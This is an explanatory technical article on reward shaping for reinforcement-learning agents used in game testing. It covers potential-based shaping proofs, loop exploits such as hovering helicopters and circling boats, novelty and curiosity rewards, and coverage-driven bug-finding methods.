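Gillberg and colleagues describe a reward function that rewards a helicopter for staying near the line between waypoints, facing the next waypoint, getting closer to it and arriving. They don't publish the weights or report any helicopters that hovered instead of landing. The numbers below are illustrative and show what a designer might check before training.

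The agent can't build up progress reward by flying back and forth, because it loses as much flying away as it gains flying back. It also has no reason to avoid reaching a waypoint in mid-air. It collects the arrival reward and starts the next leg, where it can still earn the rewards for staying on the line and facing the right way.

The last waypoint is different if landing ends the episode. Suppose that staying on the line and facing the waypoint together pay 0.2 per step, and that the landing pays 10. A helicopter that hovers in place for ever earns

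0.2 + 0.2 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.99² + … = 0.2 / (1 − 0.99) = 20

so the landing is not worth making. The best policy flies the whole route properly, then stops just short of the pad and stays there. A tester who looked only at the arrivals could wrongly report that helicopters cannot land at that spot. To make landing worthwhile, the designer would have to pay more than 20 for it or cut the hovering payment below 0.1 per step.

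The line term could make this worse, because it rises so steeply near the line that an agent hovering very steadily there would earn far more than 0.2 per step. A minimum distance in the formula would limit that reward.

The designer could instead replace the per-step reward with a penalty. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) did this for a landing task, using only negative rewards so that the agent had no reason to prolong the episode. This was possible because episodes in that task generally ended in success. In *Battlefield 2042*, however, collisions destroy the helicopter. If a crash ends the episode and each step carries a penalty of 0.2, a landing 60 steps away returns about −3.5, while crashing on the first step returns −0.2. To make landing the better option, the designer would need a crash penalty of more than about 3.3, and a larger one for longer flights.

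### Time limits, one-time bonuses and caps

Designers often try to limit a shaping term's influence by restricting how long or how often it gives reward. The table applies several such rules to the ten-metre example, one at a time.

| Rule | Walk straight to the goal | Step back and forth | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra rule | 27.8 | 50.3 | Loop a metre from the goal: 54.1 |
| Retreat costs 1 per metre | 27.8 | 0.5 | Walk straight: 27.8 |
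| Episode ends after 100 steps | 27.8 | 31.9 | Loop, then finish on the last step: 43.5 |
| Episode ends after 20 steps | 27.8 | 9.2 | Loop, then finish on the last step: 30.3 |
| Each metre pays only once | 27.8 | 1.0 | Walk straight: 27.8 |
| Approach stops paying after ten payments | 27.8 | 9.2 | Walk straight: 27.8 |

Even with a time limit of only 20 steps, the agent gains by looping first and finishing at the last moment, but it can plan this only if it can observe the time left. In the helicopter example, landing now earns 10, while landing one step later earns 0.2 now and 10 on the next step, which is worth 10.1 after discounting. Gillberg and colleagues do not list the time left among their agents' observations, so their helicopters would have had trouble timing such a delay.

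One-time bonuses remove the loop, but they also need care. The agents in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) move between street-level panoramas towards a goal. They start to earn early rewards 200 metres from the goal, and a panorama 150 metres away gives half the goal reward. To stop agents from harvesting these rewards around the goal, the researchers gave the reward for each panorama only once, and only when the agent was getting closer. An agent could still earn slightly more by taking a longer path. The researchers reported only the rewards for reaching the goal, which made it easier to compare experiments with and without shaping.

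With any one-time bonus, the agent also has to observe which places have already paid, or the reward will look random to it.

A cap works best when it matches what the agent would earn on the intended route. The ten-metre walk earns ten approach rewards, so with a cap of ten the agent gains nothing extra by looping. With a cap of thirty, its best plan is to loop twenty times and then finish. For the helicopter, capping the line and facing rewards at 5 during the final leg would make landing more rewarding than hovering forever. But if the helicopter reached the pad before earning any of these rewards, it could still gain by hovering for 25 steps before landing.

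## Which shaping terms leave the best policy unchanged, and what does the guarantee omit?

A designer has to check caps, time limits and one-time bonuses against each level separately. Potential-based shaping terms don't need this check, because Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that, under mild conditions, these terms leave the best policy unchanged in any game.

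The designer gives every state s a score, called its *potential* and written Φ(s). When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the shaping term is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor the agent already uses for its return. The agent earns reward for entering a state with a higher score and pays it back when it returns to a lower one.

### The proof

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

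[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The same happens to every state along the way, and the sum collapses (mathematicians call this telescoping) to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the episode never ends, the first part shrinks to zero, provided γ is below 1 and the potential stays within fixed limits. If the episode ends, the designer gives the final state a potential of zero. Either way, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the state where the agent started.

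Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount. The 2022 paper *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* states as a lemma that each policy's expected return falls by the average potential of the starting state. The ranking of policies stays the same, and so do the differences between their returns. Without discounting, the theorem also requires every policy to reach an end state eventually, as Klassen explains.

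### The ten-metre walk and the castle key

In the earlier example, an agent started 10 metres from a goal worth 20 and did better by stepping back and forth than by finishing. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, it rises from −10 at the start to 0 at the goal. The discount factor is 0.99.

The first step forward now gives a reward of −0.99 × 9 + 10 = 1.09, and stepping back gives −0.9. One round trip is worth 1.09 − 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.2, and repeating it forever gives a discounted total of exactly 10. Walking straight to the goal gives ten rewards that fall from 1.09 to 1.00, and their discounted total is also exactly 10. An agent that stands still at the start gets 0.1 per step, which also adds up to 10 after discounting.

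The plans now differ only in the goal's own reward, which is worth 20 × 0.99⁹, or about 18.3. Walking straight therefore returns 28.3, and looping returns 10.

The simpler repair, a penalty of 1 for each metre of retreat, did no harm in this example, but the theorem does not cover it because it lacks the factor γ. The progress term in the helicopter reward also lacks γ, though a designer could bring each leg of the flight under the theorem by multiplying the new distance by γ before subtracting it.

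The castle key works in the same way. Giving 2 points for each pick-up taught the agent to juggle the key. If the potential is instead 2 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, with the castle's discount factor of 0.9, picking up the key adds 1.8 to the reward. Dropping it one step later subtracts 2, which discounts to 1.8, so juggling gains nothing. Each step carrying the key subtracts 0.2, and leaving the castle subtracts the remaining 2. Over the intended route, these discounted terms cancel out, and the return is 3.9, the same as without shaping. According to Klassen's slides, Ng, Harada and Russell tried a similar potential on a grid where the agent had to collect numbered flags in order.

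### What the converse rules out

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates. If a shaping term does not have the potential-based form, then some choice of transitions and task reward gives a game in which no policy that is best with shaping is also best without it.

The converse means only that no other form is safe in every game. A particular bonus of another form can still be safe in a particular game, as the simple penalty for retreating shows. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) points out that the existing proofs of the converse rely on games constructed for the purpose. The course notes *Reward Shaping* state that the original proof makes a strong assumption about the game's transitions, and that Jenner and colleagues proved a similar result from weaker assumptions in 2022.

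A designer who knows the level well can therefore use other bonuses and check them by hand. The potential-based form is for designers who can't, including most people testing a game that changes every week.

### Why the final state needs a potential of zero

The proof leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T) at the end of an episode, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. Grześ gives an example with two exits. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first exit yields 1,000γ and the second yields 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the exit with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting both potentials to zero removes the problem.

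An earlier proposal was to give no shaping reward on the last step. Grześ shows that this fails, because the potentials of the states just before the two exits could be just as unequal.

In game testing, this mistake could hide a defect. Suppose the castle has its misplaced crate, which lets the agent leave in six moves without the key for a return of 5.9. The designer gives holding the key a potential of 10 and forgets to reset it to zero at the exit. The intended ten-move route then gains an extra 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5, which raises its return from 3.9 to 7.4. The trained agent fetches the key, and the tester never learns about the crate. Resetting the potential removes the extra return, so the agent takes the six-move route that uses the crate.

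Grześ applies the same rule to any state where a time limit cuts the episode short, even if that state would have its normal potential in a longer run.

### Potentials that change during training

Designers may want to revise the potential as training goes on, for example because early runs showed that it led agents into a dead end. The original proof assumed fixed scores. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended it to scores that change over time. The shaping term becomes

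F = γΦ_new(s′) − Φ_old(s)

where Φ_old is the potential in force when the agent left s, and Φ_new is the one in force when it arrived at s′. The sum still telescopes because each state enters it twice with the same score.

This is easy to get wrong. Suppose a designer doubles the potential in the ten-metre example, from −distance to −2 × distance, while the agent is stepping from 6 metres to 5. The correct shaping term is −0.99 × 10 + 6 = −3.9. A program that uses the new potential for both states gives −0.99 × 10 + 12 = 2.1, which is 6 too much. At a starting distance of 9 metres, the excess would be 9, so this error rewards the agent for being far from the goal when the potential changes.

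Many learning algorithms also store past steps and train on them repeatedly, so if the potential changes, the designer must choose which version to use for an old step. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on Devlin and Kudenko's result to keep improving a potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, could not confirm that the result applies. If the program updates the potential of only one of the two states in a stored step, the sum no longer telescopes. If it updates both, the agent faces a series of slightly different problems, each with the original best policy, and the theorem doesn't cover how learning proceeds from one to the next.

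Attempts to stretch the theorem further have also run into trouble. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) recounts how a 2015 method for converting any reward into a potential turned out, in 2022, to be capable of changing the best policy after all. The researchers who found this proposed shrinking the shaping reward to nothing by the end of training. (Similar conversions exist for novelty rewards.)

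### Adding a constant to the potential

By the theorem, the best policy is the same whether the potential is −distance or 10 − distance, but the choice can greatly change how training goes.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, use Q-learning to explain why. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the future return for every action in every state. The agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate and adjusts that estimate after each step. The estimates need initial values, which are often zero.

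In the ten-metre example with a potential of −distance, standing still at the start gives a reward of 0.1. If the agent tries that first, its estimated value for standing still rises above the initial estimates of zero for the untried actions, so it stands still again. It moves only when it occasionally chooses an action at random. Adding 10 to the potential fixes this. Standing still then gives no reward at the start and a small negative reward further along, while stepping forward still gives a positive reward.

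The goal must keep a potential of zero, which lowers the reward for the last step. The agent now gets 20 − 9 = 11 for finishing, instead of 20 + 1 = 21.

Müller and Kudenko derive the constant that cancels both the starting estimates and any fixed reward the game gives per step. They first tested how the starting estimates affect learning on a 25-by-25 grid, using the best possible potential, the true value of each state under perfect play. When the estimates started at −1 or 1, the agent still had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, the agent learned quickly but its performance took longer to stabilise. Starting at 0.01 removed that delay.

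They then kept the starting estimates fixed and varied the constant. In a grid where only the goal gave a reward, the agent found the best route within 250,000 steps only when the constant matched the starting estimates. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, with a penalty of 1 per step. The best agents there had a constant that added 1 to the reward at each step, cancelling the penalty.

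A constant can also create an unwanted incentive. In a grid with a reward of -1 per step, the matching constant made the potentials large and negative. Because the potential is set to zero wherever an episode stops, the agent then received a large reward for running out of time. In some runs, the agent kept returning to the cell where an earlier episode had timed out, and it never reached the goal.

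Shaping can also penalise progress or reward retreat when movements are very small. With a potential of 10 − distance, an agent 1 metre from the goal loses reward if it advances by less than about 9 centimetres, because the discount outweighs the gain. With a potential of −distance, an agent 10 metres away gains reward by retreating up to 10 centimetres. Game agents may act many times a second, so a single step can easily be that short.

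### A test with walls and lava

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) measured how much training can vary when the best policy stays the same. It used two 9-by-9 grid levels, one crossed by a wall and the other by a line of lava, each with a single opening. The layout changed every episode. Stepping into lava ended the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal gave a reward of up to 1, with less for slower runs, and episodes lasted at most 324 steps. The agent had no memory and saw only a square of cells, either 7 by 7 or 5 by 5.

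The researchers compared two potentials: minus the straight-line distance to the goal, which ignores obstacles, and minus the walking distance around them. They scaled both to −1 at the start. They did 160 training runs of 3 million steps each, ten for each combination of level, view and reward. They registered the conditions, measures and statistical tests in advance, except for one set of ten runs that they added after seeing the results.

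The table gives the average success rate over the whole of training, where 1 would mean success from the very beginning.

| Level and view | No shaping | Straight-line distance | Walking distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Walking distance helped a lot on the lava level. Without shaping, agents soon learned to avoid the lava but often couldn't find the opening. In five of the 7-by-7 runs examined more closely, the agent had not crossed in 88% of the episodes that ran out of time. Walking distance leads through the opening, whereas straight-line distance often leads up to the lava. Evidence that walking distance improved on no shaping was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007).

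Straight-line distance gave no clear benefit anywhere, and on the wall level with the small view it slowed learning (p = 0.002). Designers often choose straight-line distance because it needs no map. Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a drone study with a similar result, although that study's reward was not potential-based. At the highest speed, no flights succeeded with straight-line distance, while about 44% succeeded with a distance that took obstacles into account.

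A game studio could often base potentials on walking distances from its navigation mesh, but the designer would have to make up values for the odd corners that the mesh leaves out. Under the theorem, any values leave the best policy unchanged, but poor ones may keep agents away from the places a tester most wants them to visit.

#### Deaths in the lava

Agents also died in lava more often with the straight-line potential. During the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 53% of episodes ended in lava, compared with 29% for the walking-distance potential and 23% without shaping. With the smaller view, the figures were 58%, 43% and 19%.

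Khabibullaev and Dandekar had predicted an increase because of the rule about final states. Lava ends the episode, so its potential must be zero, like the goal's. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is about −0.5. A step into the lava from there gives a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gives about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent dies or finishes, so dying is never the best plan. But an agent that has just started learning has little to go on besides these immediate rewards.

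Walking distance has the same flaw but caused fewer deaths, perhaps because agents trained with it found the opening sooner or because it led them up to the lava less often. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

The researchers also tried lowering the potential of cells next to lava, but this made no detectable difference to learning. The potential of the lava itself had to stay at zero, so they could not penalise the fatal step. The change also lowered the potential of the opening, which was the only way through, because it lay in the same line as the lava.

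#### Runs that never learned

On the wall level with the small view, three of the ten runs that used walking distance for shaping never learned the task. In almost every episode, their agents moved in loops until time ran out. The other seven runs ended with success rates of 94% or more, and no run without shaping failed in this way.

The negative potential seemed a likely cause. It gives the agent a small reward for every step, even for turning on the spot, and a larger one when the agent is far from the goal. Discounting cancels this advantage over a long episode, but in the failed runs the undiscounted total was higher for running out of time (2.5 to 2.8) than for reaching the goal (2.1). In a set of runs planned after these failures, the researchers added 1 to the potential, which turned the small reward into a small penalty. In two of the ten runs the agent still never learned, so the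 step reward can't be the whole explanation.

They suggest two other possible causes without testing them. The training software rescales rewards, which may distort the shaping. The agent also has to predict a return that depends on its distance from the goal across the whole map, but its 5-by-5 view doesn't show that distance. The helicopter that could not observe its height had a similar problem.

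#### The same information as a plain bonus

In another 20 runs, ten on each level with the larger view, the agent received a reward equal to the increase in the straight-line potential whenever it moved closer, and no penalty when it moved away. The agent did not learn the task in any of these runs, and after training it looped in nearly every episode.

Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions, including the turns, and can earn about 0.118 each time. Repeating this for ever is worth about 2.0, while walking directly to the goal earns less than 2 in total, with less than 1 from the goal and less than 1 from bonuses. The potential-based version used the same distances, and on the wall level with that view the agent learned in all ten runs.

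The researchers used tiny levels and one learning algorithm with one group of settings, so the death rates and the number of stuck runs could be quite different in a commercial game. But two rewards with the same best policy can produce very different training runs there too.

### Why the learning process matters to a tester

Someone who wants only a finished policy can tolerate early deaths during training, but a tester may be using the training runs as data, as Bergdahl and colleagues did when they searched for places where players get trapped.

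A tester who counted deaths on the lava level would record more than twice as many with the straight-line potential as without shaping, and might conclude that the crossing was too dangerous, even though the level was the same in both cases. Likewise, an oracle that flags timeouts would flag nearly every episode from the three stuck runs on the wall level, even though that level has no defect.

Even a very good potential may have a drawback, because it shortens the period when the agent blunders around and is most likely to run into something nobody expected. A tester could train separate agents with different potentials and combine their records. The best policy would be the same for all of them, but they would make mistakes in different places. A death that appeared under only one potential would probably reflect the shaping more than the game.

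### Faults in the task reward

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the order of policies under the original reward, even if that order is wrong. Bahrpeyma notes that potential-based shaping assumes the task reward is already the correct objective.

OpenAI's boat-racing agent scored more by circling than by finishing the course. If a designer added a potential based on progress around the track, it would change the returns of both strategies by the same amount, so circling would still be the best policy. The agent might take longer to discover circling, which could mislead a tester who stopped training early into thinking the problem was solved.

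The designer must therefore decide which terms describe the task before using the theorem. In the illustrative helicopter reward, hovering forever at 0.2 per step was worth 20 and landing was worth 10. If the designer treats that whole formula as the task and adds a potential-based term to it, hovering is still worth 10 more than landing.

If the designer treats only the landing as the task, they can use the 0.2 as a potential instead. A helicopter that hovers in the right place then loses 0.002 per step, which totals 0.2 over an endless hover after discounting, while one that lands gets 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. Both versions of the reward use the same measurements, but only the version with the potential produces a helicopter that lands.

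## What goes wrong when agents are rewarded for novelty or coverage?

A shaping term guides an agent towards a destination, but a tester checking a whole map for defects has no single destination. One solution is to reward the agent for reaching places or situations it has rarely seen, which is called a novelty or curiosity reward. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained agents at Electronic Arts using only a novelty reward.

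### Counting visits

Their test map was 500 by 500 metres and 50 metres high, with climbable walls, elevators and long chains of jumps. The training program kept a list of points that agents had visited. When an agent was more than 5 metres from every point on the list, the program added its position as a new point with a visit count of 1. Otherwise, the count of the nearest point went up by 1. The agent then received

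r = 0.5 × (1 − N/500)

where N is the count for that point. A new point pays almost 0.5, the 250th visit pays 0.25, and the 500th pays nothing. Each point therefore acts as the centre of a cell a few metres across. The researchers settled on 5 metres by experiment. A smaller distance means more points to store and compare, while a larger one makes new points so rare that the agents struggle to learn.

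The 320 agents shared one policy and one list of the points they had reached, with a visit count for each. An episode lasted 3,000 steps, or one minute of play. The agent then restarted at a point on the list, and the program favoured points with few visits. This moved agents out to the edge of the explored area.

The agents covered 90% of the map in about 24 hours. Agents that acted at random, with the same restarts, reached only the easily accessible areas. The comparison shows that the agents needed to learn to jump and climb, but not that novelty is the best reward, since the researchers trained no agents on a different one. The 90% figure depends on their estimate that an agent could reach about 25,000 points on the map.

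The reward has no term for defects, but the researchers found many in the training records. Agents walked out of the map through a wall segment whose collision the researchers had removed on purpose. The slope of one corner also let them climb a platform without its elevator, which nobody had planned. Other agents got stuck between two objects until the physics engine threw them into the sky. The researchers also found all the traps they had planted, and one they had not, by looking for points where unusually many episodes ended.

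### What standing still earns

This reward pays on every observation, even if the agent has not moved. In a fresh cell, an agent that stands still for 500 observations collects

0.5 × [(1 − 1/500) + (1 − 2/500) + … + (1 − 500/500)] ≈ 125

That takes about ten seconds of play. If the agent instead walks across new ground at an assumed 5 metres per second, it makes about 50 observations near each point before reaching the next. It then earns about 237 from 500 observations, nearly twice as much.

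Discounting removes most of the advantage that walking has over standing still. Gordillo and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.98, so a reward one second away loses almost two-thirds of its value. Standing still is then worth about 22.5 and walking about 23.9, so an agent alone on the map would have only a weak incentive to leave a fresh cell promptly.

The shared counts help solve this problem. If all 320 agents stood in the same cell, they would use up its 500 visits in two steps. The cell yields a total reward of 125 however many agents visit it, so crowded places stop yielding any almost at once. Loitering earns a worthwhile reward only where few agents have been, and a tester may not mind an agent spending ten seconds there.

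The rewards on the whole map run out quickly. The map has 25,000 points with 500 rewarded visits each, or 12.5 million in total, and 320 agents make 960,000 observations per minute of play. If the agents spread out evenly, they would use up all the rewards in 13 minutes. Over a day of training at close to normal speed, most observations must have come from places that no longer gave a reward.

The agents also could not observe the counts. They observed their position, but a position that gave a reward of 0.5 early in training might give none an hour later. The agents could learn of the change only by going there and receiving no reward. This design conflicts with Gillberg and colleagues' advice to match every reward with an observation.

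This matters less if the tester wants the training records rather than the finished policy, as Gordillo and colleagues did. It could still cause trouble when the game changes. If a studio rebuilds a room but keeps the old counts, the agents have no incentive to go back and test it.

### What the counts leave out

The program counts only positions. In the castle level, picking up the key does not move the character, so the agent earns no more for doing it than for standing beside the key. The same is true of drawing a weapon, opening a menu or talking to a shopkeeper. An agent might do these things by accident or because they help it reach new positions, but it has no other reason to try them.

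The cells are also too coarse to capture small details. An agent on one side of a thin wall may be within 5 metres of a point on the other side. If it then squeezes through a crack in the wall, it earns no extra reward, and the coverage figure does not change.

A designer can count other parts of the game state along with position, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Tracking whether the agent holds the key doubles it. Tracking ten independent on/off switches multiplies it by 1,024, which would turn 25,000 points into 25.6 million. In a small grid experiment in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, the researchers therefore counted the agent's position and whether it held a key, but not the direction it faced or the state of the door.

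### Falling out of the map

A tester wants to know about a hole in the floor but needs only one report of it. An agent rewarded for reaching new positions could earn more reward in the empty space under the map than anywhere else in the game.

Suppose a character falls through the hole at 50 metres per second for the last minute of the episode. It drops 3 kilometres, adds up to 600 points to the list and earns close to the episode's maximum of 1,500. Measured coverage rises by as much as 2.4 percentage points, though the agent has seen no more of the level. Later falls along the same line earn less, but drifting slightly to one side reaches new points.

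To avoid rewarding agents for falling out of the area they should explore, Gordillo and colleagues let designers draw a boundary around it. The episode ends when an agent crosses the boundary. If the agent crossed at a new place, the program also saves the route as evidence for the tester.

As a side effect, the boundary gives agents a reason to avoid exits, including ones nobody has recorded yet. The reward is never negative, so an agent that leaves the map gives up whatever it could still have earned in that episode, and once it learns this, it has reason to stay inside. The agents did find several ways out, but a tester should not assume they found them all.

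### Rewarding surprise

Counting becomes impractical when a game has too many possible states to list. An alternative is to train a neural network to make predictions and reward the agent when they are wrong, since the network should predict familiar situations well and new ones badly.

*Random network distillation* is a widely used version. It starts with two neural networks that each turn a description of the current state into a list of numbers. The first, called the target, has random settings that never change, so its output is meaningless but consistent. The second, the predictor, learns to copy the target's output for the states that the agent visits. The reward is the squared difference between the two:

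r = |target(s) − predictor(s)|²

The reward is high in a new place, where the predictor is usually wrong, and falls close to zero after many visits, as the predictor is trained on that place. The program doesn't need a list of places, and training in one place also lowers the reward in similar ones.

### The noisy television

Other versions reward the agent when it fails to predict what the game will do next, so it can keep earning reward from things that stay unpredictable however often it sees them. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Burda and colleagues in which an agent with such a reward became "addicted" to a screen of flashing random images. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

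A lamp that switches on or off at random at every step is enough to distract an agent that is rewarded for prediction error. If on is 1 and off is 0, the best prediction is always 0.5, and the squared error is always 0.25. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching the lamp forever gives a total discounted reward of 0.25 / (1 − 0.99) = 25, while a new corridor gives a reward only until the network has learned what it looks like.

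Games have many such sources of noise, including rain, fire, crowds and random loot. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* cites a programmer who ran into a version of the problem while training an agent to play Pokémon, where the bushes are a natural source of noise. A tester might see an agent drawn to a waterfall and report that it was stuck. But a texture that flickers because of a rendering fault could also attract the agent, and that would be worth reporting.

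Random network distillation is less vulnerable because it does not predict the future. The lamp has only two states, and the predictor soon learns the target's output for both. But static that never repeats a pattern could still look new each time. Agents with this reward also tend to take more risks once they have used up the easy novelty, according to Forbes and colleagues. A tester who judged a level's difficulty by counting deaths would have to allow for this extra risk-taking.

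Novelty can distract an agent even when nothing is random. In another experiment in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, agents had to walk along a cliff edge to a goal 13 steps away. They found the best route in about 500 episodes without a novelty reward, but needed about 4,000 to reach similar scores with random network distillation. The researchers had removed all randomness from the level, so ordinary novelty must have been the distraction, although the paper calls this a textbook case of the noisy television.

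Gordillo and colleagues' agents did not have this problem with scenery, because the program counted only their positions. If a designer wants an agent to respond to more of the game than its own position, there is some risk that it will also respond to irrelevant details such as scenery.

### Exploring near a known route

An agent that explores everywhere may spend little time in the part of the map a designer wants to check. It also produces a huge record without indicating which routes are suspicious. *CCPT* (Sestini, Gisslén and colleagues, 2022) addressed both problems by combining a reward for novelty with recordings of an expert player.

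They built a map similar in size to Gordillo and colleagues' and chose four areas that were especially hard to reach. For each, they recorded six demonstrations of the intended route. The agent's reward at each step is

R = α × novelty + (1 − α) × imitation + goal reward

The novelty term uses random network distillation. Its networks receive only the agent's position and physical details such as velocity and whether it is climbing, so noisy scenery cannot affect it. The imitation term ranges from 0 to 1 and rises as the agent's behaviour becomes harder to tell apart from the expert's. The agent receives a goal reward of 10 for every step it spends inside the goal area.

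The program picks a new value of α between 0 and 1 for each episode and includes it in the agent's observations. At 0 the agent should copy the expert, and at 1 it should find its own way to the goal. One policy therefore learns a range of behaviour.

Rewarding an agent for every step inside an area would be risky if it had more to do afterwards. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.9, staying in the goal area is worth up to 100, while perfect imitation is worth at most 10, so the agent has little reason to explore further once it arrives. That suits a search for different routes to the same place, but would work poorly for testing what lies beyond. From 50 steps away, the same 100 is worth only about 0.5, so the other two reward terms matter more early in the route.

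After training, the program reuses the novelty measurement from the reward as part of the oracle. It takes the episodes with α of at least 0.5 in which the agent reached the goal, and uses the trained networks to calculate the average novelty along each route. Routes near the demonstrations score low because agents have followed them many times. The program flags routes that score above a threshold as suspicious, on the assumption that an unusual way of reaching the goal may depend on a defect.

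The table compares this method with three simpler rewards over all four areas.

| Reward | States covered, millions | Bugs found | Bugs highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCPT, with α changing each episode | 1.91 | 13 | 13 |
| Equal mix of novelty and imitation | 1.14 | 7 | 7 |
| Imitation only | 0.84 | 1 | 0 |
| Novelty only | 2.39 | 10 | 3 |

The novelty-only agents covered 25% more states than the CCPT agents but found three fewer bugs, so a studio that ranked the methods by coverage would have picked the wrong one for finding bugs. The difference in highlighted bugs was even larger. Without demonstrations, the program had no examples of normal play, so someone would have had to search the records for the other seven bugs.

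The test somewhat favours CCPT. The researchers planted the bugs in the map and judged the methods on the four areas they had demonstrations for. They acknowledge that the method can miss bugs far from the expert's route, and it needs a separate training run for each area. Rewarding novelty alone might do better on a map where nobody knows which areas deserve attention.

### Keeping winning and exploring separate

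CCPT adds its goals together, but Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2019) kept theirs separate in *Wuji*. They first analysed 1,349 real bugs from four commercial games, then built a testing system that tries both to win and to explore. Winning lets an agent reach later parts of a game, and exploring makes it more likely to find a bug there.

Wuji combines reinforcement learning with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of policies and varies the better ones. It selects the better ones using multi-objective optimisation, which generally keeps any policy that no other policy matches or beats on every goal.

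A multi-objective method can keep policies that a weighted sum would discard. Suppose one policy wins 90% of its games and visits 100 places, a second wins 10% and visits 900, and a third wins 50% and visits 400. Whatever weights the designer chooses, the first or second will have a higher total than the third. But neither beats the third on both goals, so a multi-objective method can keep it. The third policy may reach places that the other two never visit.

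Zheng and colleagues tested Wuji on a simple game and two commercial games. It found three bugs that the developers had not known about and later confirmed. These bugs are stronger evidence than planted ones, but there were only three.

Pursuing many goals at once can also save time. *Many-Objective Neuroevolution for Testing Games* (2025) reports an experiment that evolved neural networks to play 20 games made in Scratch, a programming language for beginners. The goal was to run as many branches of the code as possible, where a branch is one of the paths the program can take at a decision. Aiming at several branches at once instead of one at a time raised average coverage from 76% to 81% and cut search time by 93%. The search covered the easy branches with little effort, which left more time for the hard ones.

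### Running the code

Those researchers measured coverage of the code, while most of the other experiments measured coverage of the game world. Coverage can mean many other things. Coppola, Fulcini and Manzi surveyed the research in *How to Measure Game Testing* and found 26 metrics for assessing game tests, which they grouped into six categories. An agent rewarded for one metric may do badly on the others.

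Adaikkappan and colleagues argue that covering states can leave much of the code unrun. They gave each agent a target function and let it observe the *call stack*, here a list of the functions that the game had just run. They tested this in Crafter, a survival game with 94 target functions, and in a robot game built in the Godot engine, which had 24. The agents learned entirely from recorded human play. In the table, success means reaching the target function, and coverage is the share of functions that ran at least once during the evaluation. The two targeted agents use the learning method that worked best.

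| Agent | Crafter success | Crafter coverage | Robot game success | Robot game coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the testers, no target | not applicable | 79% | not applicable | 60% |
| Has a target, no call stack | 49% | 93% | 41% | 72% |
| Has a target and the call stack | 56% | 97% | 47% | 79% |

The call stack helped, but the coverage figures overstate how well the agents could reach a requested function. The best agent ran 97% of Crafter's functions but reached the requested one only 56% of the time. It had ten attempts at each of 94 targets, and a function counted as covered even if the agent ran it by accident while looking for another. An agent given no target still ran 79% of the functions.

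These results are stronger evidence for using the call stack than against state coverage. The team did not compare its agents with agents rewarded for novelty, so the experiment does not show how much code the novelty-rewarded agents would miss. An agent that learns only from recordings is also unlikely to reach functions that no tester triggered.

Running a function once doesn't test it thoroughly. The same code for dropping the key runs whether the key lands on the floor or, on one particular staircase, falls through it. An agent rewarded only for the first drop has no reason to try again on the stairs. Adaikkappan and colleagues also note that treating every function as equally important may not match developers' priorities.

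A studio can limit the coverage reward to recently changed code and still require the agent to play properly. *Synergizing Code Coverage and Gameplay Intent* (2025) tests a method called SMART that rewards both coverage and proper play, with guidance from a language model. In Overcooked and Minecraft, its agents executed more than 94% of the branches in the modified code, nearly double the figure for conventional reinforcement learning, and completed 98% of their tasks.

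### Paying the novelty reward back

A designer who rewards novelty only to help an agent reach a goal may want to keep novelty from becoming the goal itself. Forbes and colleagues showed how to turn most novelty rewards into potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The agent receives its novelty rewards as usual until the last step of the episode, when the program subtracts them all.

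The repayment has to allow for discounting. Suppose the agent earns a novelty reward of 1 on each of its first three steps, and the episode ends on the fourth. With a discount factor of 0.9, the program subtracts

1/0.9³ + 1/0.9² + 1/0.9 ≈ 3.72

on the last step. Discounted to the start of the episode, that is 2.71, exactly what the three rewards were worth. Every route through the game now has a total novelty reward of zero. The method works for any reward that does not depend on the agent's future actions, which includes visit counts and random network distillation.

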